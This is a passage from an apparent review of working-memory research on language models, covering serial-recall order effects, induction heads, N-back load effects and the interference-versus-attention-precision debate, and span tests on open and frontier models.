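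Setting the initial state of one layer to random values instead of zeros improved recall of the middle sentences, while using the same verb in every sentence worsened it. Airlangga and colleagues attribute this decline to faster forgetting, but their own measurements of frequently repeated tokens suggest slower forgetting. Interference may be a better explanation. If every sentence contains "likes", only the name distinguishes the right sentence from the others, whereas a different verb in each sentence gives the model a second cue.

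### Moving forward through a list

Although their curves differ, transformers and state-space models share a tendency to continue a list in its original order. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, compared four transformers with three recurrent or state-space models, all of them existing language models. Their prompts repeated one word several times, with random words in between, and ended with the same word. A short version would be

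cat, tree, lamp, cat, ship, moon, cat

When "cat" reappears after being followed first by "tree" and later by "ship", a model that continues a familiar order should predict one of those two words. Which one it prefers shows whether it favours the earlier or the later occurrence. Bajaj and colleagues averaged the predictions over 5,000 random prompts so that the meanings of particular words would not matter.

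All seven models gave extra probability to the words that had directly followed the repeated word. The increase was largest for later occurrences in Mistral, earlier ones in Falcon-Mamba, and those at both ends of the sequence in Recurrent-Gemma. No pattern separated the transformers from the other models. Because the words that followed different occurrences are equally valid continuations, these differences show which occurrence most affects a model's prediction, and the model may retain the others just as well.

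In a second experiment, the end of the prompt contained an extra cue, so only one continuation was correct. Most models produced the correct one, and several did best when it came from late in the prompt, but the two Mamba models did particularly poorly when it came from the last position. The paper's abstract says retrieval was weakest in the middle, but the reported results show mostly recency.

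In transformers, the tendency to move forward depends largely on induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to whatever came next. In the example, an induction head at the final "cat" would attend to "tree" and "ship". Bajaj and colleagues ranked the heads by how strongly they did this, then disabled up to 100 of the strongest. In 13 of 16 comparisons, this reduced the probability of the next word more than disabling the same number of random heads did. State-space models have no attention heads, but disabling the 5% of Falcon-Mamba's channels that contributed most to the effect reduced it by 93%, compared with 11% for random channels.

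In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), largely the same team, gave Llama and Qwen examples of 14-letter lists with their repetitions, followed by a new list to repeat. The instruction-tuned Llama moved from one letter to the next with a probability of .98. Disabling 50 induction heads lowered this to .28, while disabling 50 random heads lowered it to .90. For the instruction-tuned Qwen, disabling 50 induction heads lowered the probability from .97 to 0, while disabling 50 random heads made no difference. Disabling 100 random heads also lowered it to 0, so the test distinguishes induction heads from random ones only when enough of the network is intact.

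Ward and colleagues found that people also tend to move forward in recall, but often step back a word or skip ahead. Bajaj and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in models by giving them 500 random words and then repeating the middle one. Most models gave extra probability to the word that had come directly after it, but little or none to its other neighbours.

A head's attention can resemble human recall even when the model's answers do not. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) reports that induction heads in GPT-2 attend most to words near the earlier occurrence of the current word, and more to those after that occurrence than before it. *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025) reports that disabling about 5% of heads, those with high induction scores, eliminated the preference for nearby words in the models' output.

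An induction head also works much like chaining, which suggests a test based on errors. After wrongly starting the list A, B, C with B, people tend to say A next, but a model that relies on induction heads should say C. Comparing these errors would show more about how a model recalls order than comparing two curves that slope the same way.

The preference for moving forward may also affect questions about position. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (*The Position Curse*, 2026) asked models for the nth item from the start or end of a short list. On 20-letter lists, Qwen3.5-9B was right 83.9% of the time when counting from the start but only 16.1% when counting from the end, even though it could count the letters in a list almost perfectly. Claude Opus 4.6 got the second-to-last letter of a four-letter list wrong 27% of the time. Reasoning before answering helped the larger Qwen models considerably,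 but they still made frequent errors. So a model can favour recent text when answering questions about its content but struggle to find a recent item by its position.

### Why WorM's transformers showed no curve

The simplest explanation is still that the transformers never learned the serial-recall task and were guessing. The experiments above suggest what might have happened if they had learned it, but nobody has tested these explanations on WorM itself.

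The response format would have hidden some forms of primacy. Salvatore and colleagues' free-recall models remembered nearly every word, so their primacy appeared mainly in where they started. WorM requires every model to start with the first pattern and continue in order, which leaves only accuracy to compare. If a transformer had mastered the task, its accuracy would have been flat as well. This happened in Morita's experiment, where the transformer could solve the recognition task by comparing each test integer directly with every integer on the list. (Large language models also tend to have flat curves in recognition tests.)

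Training demands could matter too. WorM tests every position in a list equally often, without the extra practice on recent items that accompanied the U-shape in GPT-2. On Salvatore and colleagues' account, equal testing should favour primacy but not recency. But WorM's LSTMs showed both. Extra practice on recent items therefore cannot be the only source of recency, unless the LSTMs did better at the end only because they eliminated locations they had already chosen.

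A direct test would train two versions of WorM's transformers, one with equal practice on every position and one with extra practice on the last patterns, and stop when they clearly beat guessing but still made errors. If recency appeared only with the extra practice, the training demand would be the likely cause. If accuracy was flat across positions in both versions, something else would have to explain the result, perhaps the response format or the architecture.

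## The N-back task: whether language models show a human-like load limit

Large language models' N-back scores, like those of WorM's transformers, may be a poor measure of memory. The models are given the task as a written instruction, and if they misinterpret it, their scores can fall as N grows, just as they would if the models were reaching a memory limit.

### One stream, three rules

The table applies three N-back rules to the same six letters. Only repeats that are off by one step count as lures here, and a dash means there is no earlier letter to compare with.

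| Letter | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | – | – | – |
| Q | no match | – | – |
| L | lure | match | – |
| H | no match | no match | no match |
| Q | no match | lure | match |
| Q | match | lure | lure |

Suppose the instructions call for 2-back, but a model compares each letter with the one just before it. It misses the match at the second L and marks the last Q as a match, so it scores no hits and one false alarm. The same model would score perfectly under 1-back instructions. Together, these scores would suggest that it can hold one letter in memory but not two, even though it made the 1-back comparison both times and its ability to hold two was never tested.

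### GPT-3.5 and a capacity of about three

*Assessing Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (Gong, 2023) reported the first N-back tests of a language model. For each N from 1 to 3, ChatGPT received 50 sequences of 24 letters, one letter at a time, with eight matches in each sequence. In a spatial version, the letter X appeared in one cell of a typed 3 × 3 grid, and the model had to compare positions. Sensitivity (d') fell sharply as N rose, and Gong judged it comparable to published human results.

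In *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, Gong, Wan and Wang (2024) added more versions of the task and compared GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, with seven other models. They concluded that GPT-3.5's capacity was about 3, close to the usual human estimate.

They also tested whether d' was reliably above 1, a level that corresponds, for example, to 69% hits and 31% false alarms. The table gives the effect sizes. An effect size of 1 means that d' was above 1 in every sequence, and −1 means that it was below 1 in every sequence. An effect size of 0 means that the sequences above and below 1 balanced out. Asterisks mark d' values significantly above 1.

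| Model and version | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, letters | 1.00* | .64* | .27* |
| GPT-3.5, letters, reasoning before answering | 1.00* | .82* | .13 |
| GPT-3.5, letters, with feedback | 1.00* | .11 | −.08 |
| GPT-3.5, letters, with noise | −.03 | −.53 | −.64 |
| GPT-3.5, 3 × 3 grid | 1.00* | −.32 | −.40 |
| GPT-3.5, 7 × 7 grid | .99* | .88* | .19 |
| GPT-4, letters | 1.00* | 1.00* | 1.00* |

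The estimate of 3 fits only the basic letter task, and barely, since the 3-back result has a p value of .048. By the same standard, GPT-3.5 would have a capacity of 1 on the small grid and 2 on the large one. With noise in the input, it no longer reliably exceeded a d' of 1 even on 1-back, which requires remembering only one letter. A fixed number of memory slots would not produce these differences.

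In *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?*, Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found the same improvement with larger grids in other models, even though larger grids have more positions to tell apart. They traced much of the effect to lures, which are misleading repeats. If positions are random, any two match one time in nine on a 3 × 3 grid but only one time in 49 on a 7 × 7 grid, so larger grids contain fewer lures.

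GPT-4 had a d' above 1 in every sequence at every load. Its scores still varied with N, but the test stopped at 3-back, which was too low to find its limit. The other six models, all with 13 billion weights or fewer, did not reliably exceed a d' of 1 even on 1-back. Their scores also did not change significantly with N, so they may not have been doing the task.

The finding of a human-like capacity therefore applies to GPT-3.5 in 2023. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin et al., 2026) reports average accuracies of 98% for Claude Opus 4.6, 93% for GPT-5.4 and 87% for people on a more recent set of 1-, 2- and 3-back tests.

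### Did the models do the right task?

Hu and Lewis (2025), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, questioned whether even GPT-3.5's result reflected memory. They reused Gong and colleagues' letter sequences but had the models name the two letters they were comparing. For the last Q in the stream above, the correct 2-back answer is "q and h are different", while a model following the 1-back rule would write "q and q are identical".

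The letter a model names can show which rule it is following, even when its verdict is correct. When H follows Q and L, the correct verdict is "different" under both the 1-back and 2-back rules, but a model following 2-back names Q rather than L. Hu and Lewis therefore scored retrieval accuracy, the share of answers that named the right earlier letter. Each test began with instructions and a worked example of 24 letters.

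| Model | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 100% | 9% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 14% | 17% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 15% | 20% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 100% | 14% | 22% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 51% | 43% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 57% | 36% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 100% | 81% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 99% | 93% |

A fall from 100% to 9% is far steeper than a gradual limit would predict. To find out what the models were doing instead, Hu and Lewis examined a weak model (Qwen 1.5 14B), a middling one (Gemma 2 27B) and a strong one (Llama 3.1 70B) in two ways.

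First, they wrote out complete sets of answers that followed the 1-back, 2-back or 3-back rule, and measured the probability each model assigned to the letters named in them. If a model interprets 2-back instructions correctly, it should assign the highest probability to the 2-back answers. For Qwen, the 1-back answers were the most probable whatever the instructions, even after a worked example. The 1-back answers were also the most probable for Gemma when it had only the instructions, but a worked example corrected this. For Llama, the correct answers were the most probable with the instructions alone.

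Second, they let the models answer freely and followed their answers letter by letter. On 2-back, Qwen gave 1-back answers almost every time from start to finish, and Llama almost never did. Gemma's answers were mostly correct at first, but 1-back answers became more common about halfway through the sequence. On 3-back it switched sooner, mainly to 2-back answers. An average over the whole sequence hides this change and makes Gemma seem to remember about half of what it should.

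Gemma's earlier answers stay in its input, so it might infer the wrong rule from a few mistakes. Hu and Lewis tested this by replacing its first answers with their own. The more 1-back answers they inserted, the more often Gemma continued with 1-back, despite the instructions and the worked example.

They describe GPT-3.5 as drifting in the same way, and its average scores resemble Gemma's. But the letter-by-letter results they present for this group are Gemma's, and the probability tests covered only open models. Drift is therefore a plausible but unestablished explanation for GPT-3.5's low scores on 2-back and 3-back.

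### Drift could begin with a memory error

Qwen's behaviour is hard to attribute to memory. In another test, Hu and Lewis gave it practice sequences of only four letters and corrected it after each one. It needed two correct responses in a row to go on to the real test but did not manage this in ten attempts. Four letters should not overload a model that can read several pages of text.

Gemma's case is less clear. A 1-back answer on a 2-back task can mean that the model has adopted the wrong rule, or that it looked for the letter two back and retrieved the adjacent one instead. If retrieval errors come first and the model then copies its own mistakes, drift would be a consequence of poor retrieval. This possibility fits Hu and Lewis's finding that Gemma's accuracy on the rest of the sequence stayed fairly low even after they inserted correct answers.

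Attention only partly showed which letter a model was trying to retrieve. In the better Qwen model, the attention head most focused on the correct earlier letter gave it 72% of its attention on average, compared with 39% in the weaker one. But in Llama 3.1 70B, the most accurate model, the highest average for any head was under 9%.

### Changing the prompt

Practice with feedback, the usual preparation for people doing N-back, did not consistently help the models. Gemma's retrieval accuracy rose from 57% to 61% on 2-back but fell from 36% to 31% on 3-back. Llama's stayed at 99% on 2-back but dropped from 93% to 62% on 3-back. Llama's memory presumably had not changed, so the 31-point drop from introducing the task differently suggests that no single score should be treated as its capacity.

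Having the model write out the recent letters before each answer helped much more. On 2-back, these were the current letter and the two before it. Even the weak models improved greatly, though they still lagged somewhat on 3-back. Each response contained a short list that the model could update by adding the new letter and dropping the oldest. Hu and Lewis included this result only for comparison, because the format amounts to rehearsal, and people would not have time to recite the recent letters at every step.

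### Up to 10-back

Hu and Lewis then tested Llama 3.1 70B on every load from 1-back to 10-back. They also tried a curriculum, in which the prompt gave worked examples of all the easier versions before the test version. Retrieval accuracy declined gradually with N, and the curriculum helped most at high loads.

The published percentages for 8-, 9- and 10-back all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 1,200, which is 50 sequences of 24 letters. They therefore seem to include the first N letters of each sequence, where the correct answer is "none" because there is no letter N positions back. The table also gives estimates for the remaining letters, assuming that Llama got all of the first N right.

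| Load | Published, no curriculum | Remaining letters, no curriculum | Published, curriculum | Remaining letters, curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-back | 75% | 63% | 80% | 70% |
| 9-back | 66% | 46% | 80% | 68% |
| 10-back | 57% | 26% | 72% | 51% |

On this estimate, Llama identified the letter from ten steps back about half the time with the curriculum and a quarter without it. Both rates are better than picking one of the last ten letters at random would give, but the decline is considerably steeper than it appears from the published averages.

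Misunderstanding the task probably doesn't explain most of that decline. At every load from 1-back to 9-back, Llama assigned the highest probability to answers that followed the correct rule. Answers off by one position came next, and the probability fell about equally in both directions with distance from the correct position. Hu and Lewis take this to mean that the model understood the task. It also suggests some confusion between neighbouring positions, which lures exploit in people. Their objection therefore undermines the estimate of 3 for GPT-3.5, but the strongest model they tested still shows a load effect.

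### What a later study has to rule out

Before interpreting a drop in N-back performance as N increases as a memory limit, researchers need to check which rule the model's answers follow, by scoring the same answers against 1-back, 2-back, 3-back and so on to see which fits best. Liang and colleagues did this with the probabilities that Qwen2.5 models gave to "match" and "no match". Under 2-back and 3-back instructions, the probabilities fitted a 1-back rule best, so the large drop in d' from 1-back to 2-back is weak evidence of limited capacity. Researchers should also score early and late letters separately, since a model that drifts to another rule partway through may still follow the right rule on average.

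The study also needs to prevent the model from building on its own errors. One solution is to show it the correct answers to all earlier letters before each new one. A mistake then affects only one letter, and the model always has examples of the right rule. This separates the difficulty of retrieving a letter from the effect of earlier mistakes. However, people doing the task usually don't know whether their last answer was correct, and the format may make a model look steadier than it would be in ordinary use.

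Forgetting alone cannot explain the lowest scores in Wang and colleagues' tests. Qwen3-30B-Instruct scored 0% and Llama 3.3 70B scored 32%, although random answers to a two-choice question would be right about half the time. When Llama was instead prompted to simulate a human participant, its score rose to 62%, so its low score was largely due to how it responded to the instructions.

Task drift does not explain every decline, however. In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) checked which rule best fit the models' responses and gave the models correct earlier answers, but performance still fell with load.

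## Why N-back performance falls with load: attention precision or interference

All 15 language models that Gong tested did worse on the N-back test as N grew, even though a transformer still has every earlier letter in its input. Hu and Lewis found that weaker models drift to an easier rule, but this explains little of the decline, because the correct rule fit the answers best in 76 of 90 cases.

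The failure must therefore happen either when the model looks up the earlier letter or when it uses that letter to answer. In the precision account, the lookup fails because attention spreads from the target, the letter N positions back, to the letters beside it. In the interference account, the model finds the target, but the content of other letters corrupts the decision.

### How neighbours take attention from the target

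A transformer gives every position a score and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

weight of position j = e^(score of j) / sum of e^(score) over all positions

Because the attention weights add up to 1, giving more weight to one letter leaves less for the others. Suppose a model doing 2-back gives the target a score of 3, the letters on either side of it 2 each, and five other letters 0.

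| Letter | Score | e^score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two back (target) | 3 | 20.1 | 50% |
| One back | 2 | 7.4 | 19% |
| Three back | 2 | 7.4 | 19% |
| Each of the five others | 0 | 1.0 | 2.5% |

The target has the highest score but gets only half the attention, and its two neighbours together get more than a third. If either neighbour repeats the current letter, the model may wrongly treat it as a match. With 15 more letters at a score of 0, the target's share would fall to 37%.

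With more letters, the target's attention score must exceed the others by a larger margin to keep the same attention weight. If each of K other letters scores at least Δ below the target, the target's weight is at least 1/(1 + Ke^−Δ). Guaranteeing a weight of 90% requires a Δ of 3.8 with five other letters and 5.3 with 23.

This explains why long sequences could be a problem, but not why a larger N should be, because the twentieth letter has 19 letters before it whether the task is 1-back or 6-back. The precision account also has to explain why attention would be less precise when the target is further back.

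Gong and Zhang (2024), in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, proposed that transformers have more difficulty learning to attend to distant targets. They trained 50 transformers for each N, each with one layer and one attention head, on 800 sequences of 24 letters. Attention was spread almost evenly at first and gradually concentrated on the letter N positions back. Accuracy still fell as N rose from 1 to 6, roughly in line with the logarithm of N.

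They measured the spread of attention by its entropy, which is 0 when all the weight falls on one letter and highest when every letter gets the same weight. Entropy rose with N as accuracy fell. However, they summed the entropy over all 24 letters, including the first N, which have no target to attend to. A 6-back sequence has six such letters and a 1-back sequence has one, so these letters could account for some of the rise.

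Gong and Zhang also found that accuracy at a letter was higher when its target received more attention. But they pooled measurements from all of training, during which both accuracy and attention to the target would increase anyway. Most of their larger models, which had two layers or more heads, scored above 95% at every N tested, and accuracy declined only slightly as N increased. They warned that their results do not apply directly to large language models, which are far more complex.

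### Letters that mix

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) argued for interference in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* (the main title of the conference version is *In-context Superposition*). They found that a two-layer transformer could learn working-memory tasks perfectly when trained on them. Pretrained language models have many more layers, yet their performance fell with load, and their errors leaned towards recent items. The transformer design therefore does not impose the limit by itself, and something about how language models come to do the task must be responsible.

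Xiong and colleagues traced the errors to overlapping representations. At the point where it answers, a model mixes several letters together instead of copying only the one it needs, and must then suppress the irrelevant ones. Botvinick and Plaut's recurrent network had a similar problem, but it had to store the whole list in one set of units, whereas a transformer mixes the letters even though it has a separate entry for each.

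When Xiong and colleagues suppressed information about item identity inside the models, performance improved. This is causal evidence that item content impairs performance, but it does not rule out the precision account. Attention that spreads to neighbouring letters would also mix their content with the target's and produce errors that favour nearby letters.

Xiong and colleagues also report that models with better working memory tend to score higher on standard benchmarks of general ability, and compare this with the link between working memory and intelligence in people. The correlation is hard to interpret because a model that follows instructions better should do better on both kinds of test, whatever its memory is like. The relationship may also depend on load. In Gong's results, Qwen2.5-14B is far better than the older Pythia-6.9B at 1-back but only slightly better at 6-back.

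### Where attention goes when a model is wrong

Gong, who had co-written the precision account two years earlier, tested it against the interference account. The test used 15 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The prompt contained an instruction and three solved sequences, followed by 24 letters, four of which were lures. The table gives d' for three of the models and the median for all 15.

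| Load | Pythia-70M | Pythia-6.9B | Qwen2.5-14B | Median of 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-back | 1.25 | 3.19 | 4.28 | 2.57 |
| 2-back | 1.52 | 1.93 | 2.42 | 1.93 |
| 3-back | 1.40 | 1.26 | 1.60 | 1.40 |
| 4-back | 0.03 | 1.07 | 1.29 | 0.91 |
| 5-back | 0.45 | 1.08 | 1.41 | 0.73 |
| 6-back | −0.06 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 0.52 |

Most errors involved lures. At 2-back, the median model answered "match" to 79% of lures that were off by one position, but to 4% of other non-matches. The models' answers evidently depended on whether a letter had appeared recently, and much less on its exact position.

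Gong first used activation patching to find the attention heads that do the task. This method uses two sequences that differ only in the target letter, which changes the correct answer from "match" to "no match". Gong copied one head's output from the first run into the second and measured how far the answer moved back toward "match". One head usually dominated, and at 2-back it could restore between 16% and 73% of the difference on its own, depending on the model.

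Gong then looked at where the five most important heads attended when a model missed a true match. Under the precision account, attention should have slipped to a neighbouring letter on these misses. In the median model, the heads were off target on only 16% of misses at 2-back, 7% at 3-back and 8% at 4-back. On 41% to 57% of misses, the heads attended to the target but their output already pointed to the wrong answer. On another 27% to 43%, their output pointed to the right answer, but later layers lost it.

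Gong's standard for being on target is fairly lenient, though. The target only had to receive at least as much attention as each of the two lines next to it. A head that gave the target 10% of its attention, the two neighbouring lines 8% each and the rest of the prompt 74% would meet this standard.

The medians are also unrepresentative of the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, in which the heads were off target on 68% of misses at 2-back and 51% at 3-back. Gong found that larger models spread the task over more heads, so the top five may be a poor guide to what this model is doing. Still, the attention evidence is weakest in the model closest to current ones.

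On 91% to 96% of false alarms on lures, a neighbouring line received more attention than the target. Gong's explanation is that these heads attend by content, to an earlier copy of the current letter. That copy is the target on a match trial but the lure on a lure trial, so attending to the lure is what such a head should do. The mistake comes afterwards, when the model treats a copy in the wrong place as a match. The attention pattern is therefore weaker evidence for the precision account than it first appears.

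To avoid that mistake, a model must represent how far back the copy was. Gong tested for this information with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to tell matches from lures using the model's internal activity at the current letter. The probe's score is the chance that it rates a random match above a random lure, so 0.5 equals guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Median score for telling matches from lures | 2-back | 3-back |
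|---|---|---|
| The model's own preference for "match" | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| The probe, at the best of nine depths | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The probe remained accurate when the model was wrong, identifying 95% of the model's false alarms as lures at 2-back and 86% at 3-back. The information was clearest in the middle layers and faded towards the output. In Qwen2.5-14B the probe was almost perfect at both loads, while the model's own scores were 0.81 and 0.64. This is the best evidence against the idea that the models cannot tell neighbouring positions apart. It does not prove that they use the information, because a classifier can detect a pattern in a network's activity that does not affect the network's answers.

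### Sharpening attention and removing distractors

Gong next changed the models' internal activity directly. Sharpening multiplies a head's attention scores by a constant before the softmax. With a multiplier of 1.5, the scores of 3, 2 and 0 in the earlier example become 4.5, 3 and 0, and the target's share rises from 50% to 67%. If performance falls with load because attention is spread out, sharpening should help considerably.

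For the opposite test, Gong averaged a model's activity for each of the 20 letters to find the part that encodes letter identity, then removed half of that part from every earlier letter except the target. The model still had information that something had appeared at each position, but its information about which letter each distractor was had been weakened.

| Change to the model | Median change in d' |
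|---|---|
| Sharpen the top three heads | +0.05 |
| Flatten the top three heads | −0.32 |
| Replace the top ten heads' output with its average | −0.93 |
| Do the same to ten random heads | 0.00 |
| Remove half of the distractors' letter content | +0.60 |
| Remove a random part of the activity, equally large | −0.03 |
| Remove the target's letter content instead | −1.54 |

The figures for flattening and for removing the target come from 2-back and 3-back, and the rest also include 4-back. Removing distractor content raised d' in 42 of 43 combinations of model and load. The largest gain was in Qwen2.5-14B at 3-back, where d' rose from 1.60 to 3.38, well above the model's normal 2.42 at 2-back. Sharpening all the heads at once gave the best result in only 2 of 30 combinations, while flattening them slightly was best in 19.

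Gong also repeated Xiong and colleagues' version of the intervention, which removes a single direction of activity at the positions where the model answers. This version raised d' by a median of 0.11. The two studies also differ in which models benefited most. Xiong and colleagues' method helped the weakest models most, while the benefit of Gong's method grew with model size.

A simple formula shows why removing distractors can do so much more than sharpening a few heads:

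d' = (S + B) / √(D + Z)

S is the separation that the target itself produces between matches and non-matches. B is the bias from distractors, which is negative when lures push non-matches towards "match". D is the variance that distractors add to the decision, and Z is the variance from everything else. With S = 2, B = −0.5, D = 1 and Z = 0.5, d' is 1.22. Removing half the distractor content halves B and cuts D to a quarter, which raises d' to 2.02. Sharpening one head removes only that head's distractor content, and many other heads contribute too.

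By the same formula, removing all the content should help even more. In the actual models it helped less, by a median of 0.46, and the formula doesn't explain why.

The gain of 0.60 is weaker evidence for interference than it looks, because the experimenter has to specify the target letter for the intervention. If a model answered "match" to any letter it had seen recently, blurring every letter except the target would make the lures look less like repeats, and d' would rise even without interference. A model whose attention spilled onto neighbouring letters would also improve, because it would pick up less of their content.

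Sharpening is also only a partial test of the precision account. It can correct attention that is spread too thinly, but if a head selects items by content and already gives a lure the most weight, sharpening increases that weight.

Misses are harder to explain by a loose rule, because the target is also a recent repeat, so a model that accepted every repeat would catch it. Misses are also the trials on which attention was mostly on target. But removing distractor content mainly reduced false alarms, from a median of 23% to 9%, while hits rose only from 81% to 83%. Gong reset the threshold for answering "match" after each intervention, so the two rates are not independent. Still, the evidence that other letters cause false alarms is stronger than the evidence that they cause misses.

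Testing on sequences without lures (misleading repeats) would help separate the explanations. If d' still fell with N, and removing distractor content still raised it, the letters must interfere even without lures. If the decline disappeared, a loose rule would be the simpler explanation.

### Why a second layer removes the decline

Gong also trained 300 new copies of the one-layer transformer that the precision account was based on, 50 for each N from 1 to 6. Their d' fell from 2.67 to 2.15, but the cause was different from the one Gong and Zhang had proposed.

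A single attention layer outputs a weighted average of the letters' codes. If the weights are fixed, the decision is just a score for the earlier letter plus a score for the current one. Write f for the first score and g for the second, and take the letters K and T. The two matching pairs, KK and TT, have a combined score of

f(K) + g(K) + f(T) + g(T)

The scores of the two non-matching pairs, KT and TK, have the same total as those of the two matching pairs, because both totals contain the same four terms. So the matching pairs cannot both score above a threshold while the non-matching pairs both score below it, however accurately the model has located the target. When Gong fixed the attention of trained one-layer models on the current letter and the target, d' stayed within 0.07 of zero.

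A one-layer model can therefore detect a match only if the letters change where it attends. For example, it might attend more to the target when the two letters are the same, and use that difference to detect the match. Every model trained on 1-back attended more to matching targets. Only 18% of the models trained on 6-back did, and the others attended less to them. Across the 300 models, d' had a correlation of 0.62 with how much attention to the target differed between matches and non-matches.

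The models' ability to separate neighbouring positions, by contrast, hardly predicted d'. At 1-back, the target's position gave it an average lead of 4.5 over an adjacent position, so a lure with the same letter would receive about 1% of the target's weight. The lead grew to 6.7 at 5-back and then dropped to 3.6 at 6-back, while d' declined over the whole range. Sharpening attention made these models worse at every load from 1-back to 5-back, because they used some of the attention that fell on other letters to compute the answer.

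Softmax competition still matters in these small models. Gong replaced it with a version that weights each position independently, and with another that gives weight only to the highest-scoring positions. Both changes raised d' and flattened its decline with N. So the precision account was right that competition for attention limits a one-layer transformer, but the decline doesn't come from blurring between neighbouring positions.

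With two layers, the comparison becomes easy. The first layer copies the letter from N positions earlier into the current position, and the second layer can then compare it with the current letter. Gong's two-layer models used residual connections, which preserve the current letter when the first layer adds the copy. With learned position codes, these models made almost no errors, with a d' between 6.4 and 7.2 at every N. One model that learned all six loads, with a cue indicating N, did even better.

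The copying step depends on how the model represents position. It fails with ALiBi because this scheme lowers a position's attention score steadily with distance, so the most recent of several equally suitable letters always scores highest. Models with ALiBi or no position code reached a d' of only 1.3 to 1.8. Gong's theory did not predict that they would fail even at 1-back, since the letter just before the current one is the easiest for ALiBi to favour.

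The 15 language models have between 6 and 48 layers, enough for the two-layer solution, but they seem not to have learned it or not to apply it when prompted. This may be because, in ordinary text, finding an earlier occurrence of a word is useful far more often than finding the word exactly four positions back. That would fit with the heads searching by content, though Gong did not test what in the training text produced this behavior. Pythia-type models learn the 2-back task early in training, with d' rising from chance to nearly its final level between steps 1,000 and 8,000.

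Some models without attention also show the decline. Gong trained several recurrent models on N-back, including an LSTM, a linear recurrent unit (LRU) and a selective state-space model (the same kind as Mamba). With a state of 512 numbers, the LSTM and LRU solved every load, but the state-space model's d' fell from 8.2 to 2.9 as load increased. With only 32 numbers, the LSTM's d' fell from 8.2 to 1.8, while the LRU's barely declined. Even 32 numbers can easily hold six letters, so these declines probably come from how a model uses its state.

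### How far the comparison with people goes

People are also typically slower and less accurate on lures, according to *Does Extreme Language Control Training Improve Cognitive Control?*, which compared interpreters with language teachers and monolinguals. The paper attributes this to constant updating, which makes it harder to keep relevant letters apart from outdated ones.

Interference accounts of human memory explain such errors in much the same way as Gong explains the models' errors, by proposing that the items are available but compete when a person has to use one of them. Oberauer's finding that people confuse words within a list but rarely choose words from outside it is also consistent with this explanation. The models' errors resemble human errors in kind, but Gong does not compare the 79% false-alarm rate with a human rate on the same sequences. The models, unlike most human participants,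 also saw the correct answer to every earlier letter.

A transformer's input cannot fade, so its performance must fall with load because of how it retrieves or uses that input. In people, interference could operate alongside a limit on storage, so a transformer that fails without such a limit does not show that people lack one.

Gong's results come from a single task with artificial letter sequences and don't cover frontier models. Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no errors at the loads in Wang and colleagues' N-back tests, but it might still fail at higher loads or on tasks that require more rearrangement. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* suggests that interference during manipulation may limit frontier models, and *Unable to Forget* (2025) reports that old values compete with updated ones in models of many sizes. It is unknown whether these failures share the mechanism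 that Gong found in N-back.

When people answer wrongly on a lure, they may have retrieved the wrong letter, or retrieved the right one and then misused it. Researchers cannot tell which from the responses alone. They can intervene in the brain, but only coarsely. *Language and Memory Improvements following tDCS of Left Lateral Prefrontal Cortex* used a weak current through the scalp to stimulate a region involved in resolving conflict between items. No current method can degrade a person's memory of the letter three positions back and leave the letter two back intact.

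## Span, recall and recognition tests on large language models

Language models with middling N-back scores can do far better than people on other standard tests of working memory. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) gave six open models forward and backward digit span, N-back and two complex span tasks. In operation span, the model checked a sum and then saw a number to remember. In reading span, it judged whether a sentence made sense and then saw a word to remember. Small changes in a prompt can change a model's answers, so the researchers averaged the results over 30 versions of the prompts.

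| Accuracy (%) | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back | Operation span | Reading span | 15 digits backwards | 50 digits forwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 99 | 75 | 72 | 93 | 97 | 21 | 99 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 91 | 72 | 69 | 92 | 98 | 59 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76 | 68 | 67 | 99 | 92 | 18 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93 | 82 | 82 | 99 | 94 | 83 | 100 |
| Qwen2-7B | 99 | 89 | 85 | 96 | 66 | 0 | 100 |
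| Qwen2-72B | 78 | 74 | 70 | 93 | 97 | 51 | 100 |
| People (estimates) | 98 | 91 | 75 | 53 | 48 | 0 | 0 |

The human figures are rough estimates from earlier studies. They are zero for the digit lists because people can usually repeat only about seven digits forwards and five backwards. All six models repeated 50 digits almost perfectly, and the researchers found no upper limit. The models' scores for reversing 15 digits ranged from 0% to 83%.

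### Superhuman on one test, human-like on another

In a forward digit span test, a transformer copies text that is still in its input. *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory* (2025) raises this as a general objection to such tests. People see the items one after another and must remember them, while a model usually has all of them in its context and can look up the answer. On this view, a span of 50 digits measures how well a model copies rather than how much it can hold in memory.

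The same objection applies to complex span, because the items stay in the model's input while it processes the sums and sentences. The lists are also short, with two to six words in reading span, so it is surprising that models made any errors. Qwen2-7B copied 50 digits perfectly but scored only 66% on reading span. De Langis and colleagues conclude that processing other information makes it harder for a model to retrieve what it needs. The instructions could also add to the difficulty, because the model must recall only the words since the last recall cue.

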